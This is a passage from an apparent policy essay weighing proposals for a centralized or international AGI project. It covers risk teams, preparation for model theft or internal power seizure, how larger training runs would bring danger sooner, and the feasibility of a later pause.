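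*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a risk team, separate from the managers, estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage of development. It also proposes that the project prepare for the theft of a model or an internal seizure of power. These measures would help against mistakes and a conspiracy by a few employees, but less against a conspiracy by the project's most powerful government.

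The 2024 note concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging Western projects is "probably net bad". It mainly makes a different comparison from Forethought's 2026 plan, so the two are less inconsistent than they look. The 2024 note compares a single Western project with several, while the 2026 plan prefers an international project to an American government monopoly and is less sure that it would be better than well-regulated companies. The choice therefore depends partly on whether AI development will end up in one place anyway. In Forethought's newsletter version, the author reports having grown more hesitant about an international project, because of a new expectation that AI abilities will rise more slowly and greater hope that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe.

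A joint project might also bring the danger sooner. Forethought wants the project to pay for training runs three or ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt. If compute for top models kept growing at its past rate of about 4.5 times a year, a threefold increase would make a training run of a given size happen about nine months earlier, and a tenfold increase about eighteen months earlier.

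Forethought accepts this drawback because the project could use its lead to pause later, when early AGI could help with safety research and a month of work might achieve far more than it would now. But the project would have to stop just as its product became most valuable, and governments that had spent a trillion dollars to beat China might refuse. China might also have kept pace, in which case they would have reached the dangerous stage sooner without gaining any time to deal with it.

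Brundage's order of work would reduce this risk because members would have to secure their data centres and agree on a safety plan before they combined their computing power. But the companies would keep competing in the meantime. A binding limit on outside training runs could hold them back while the project prepared, though governments would have to agree on that limit and enforce it before the project had a lead.
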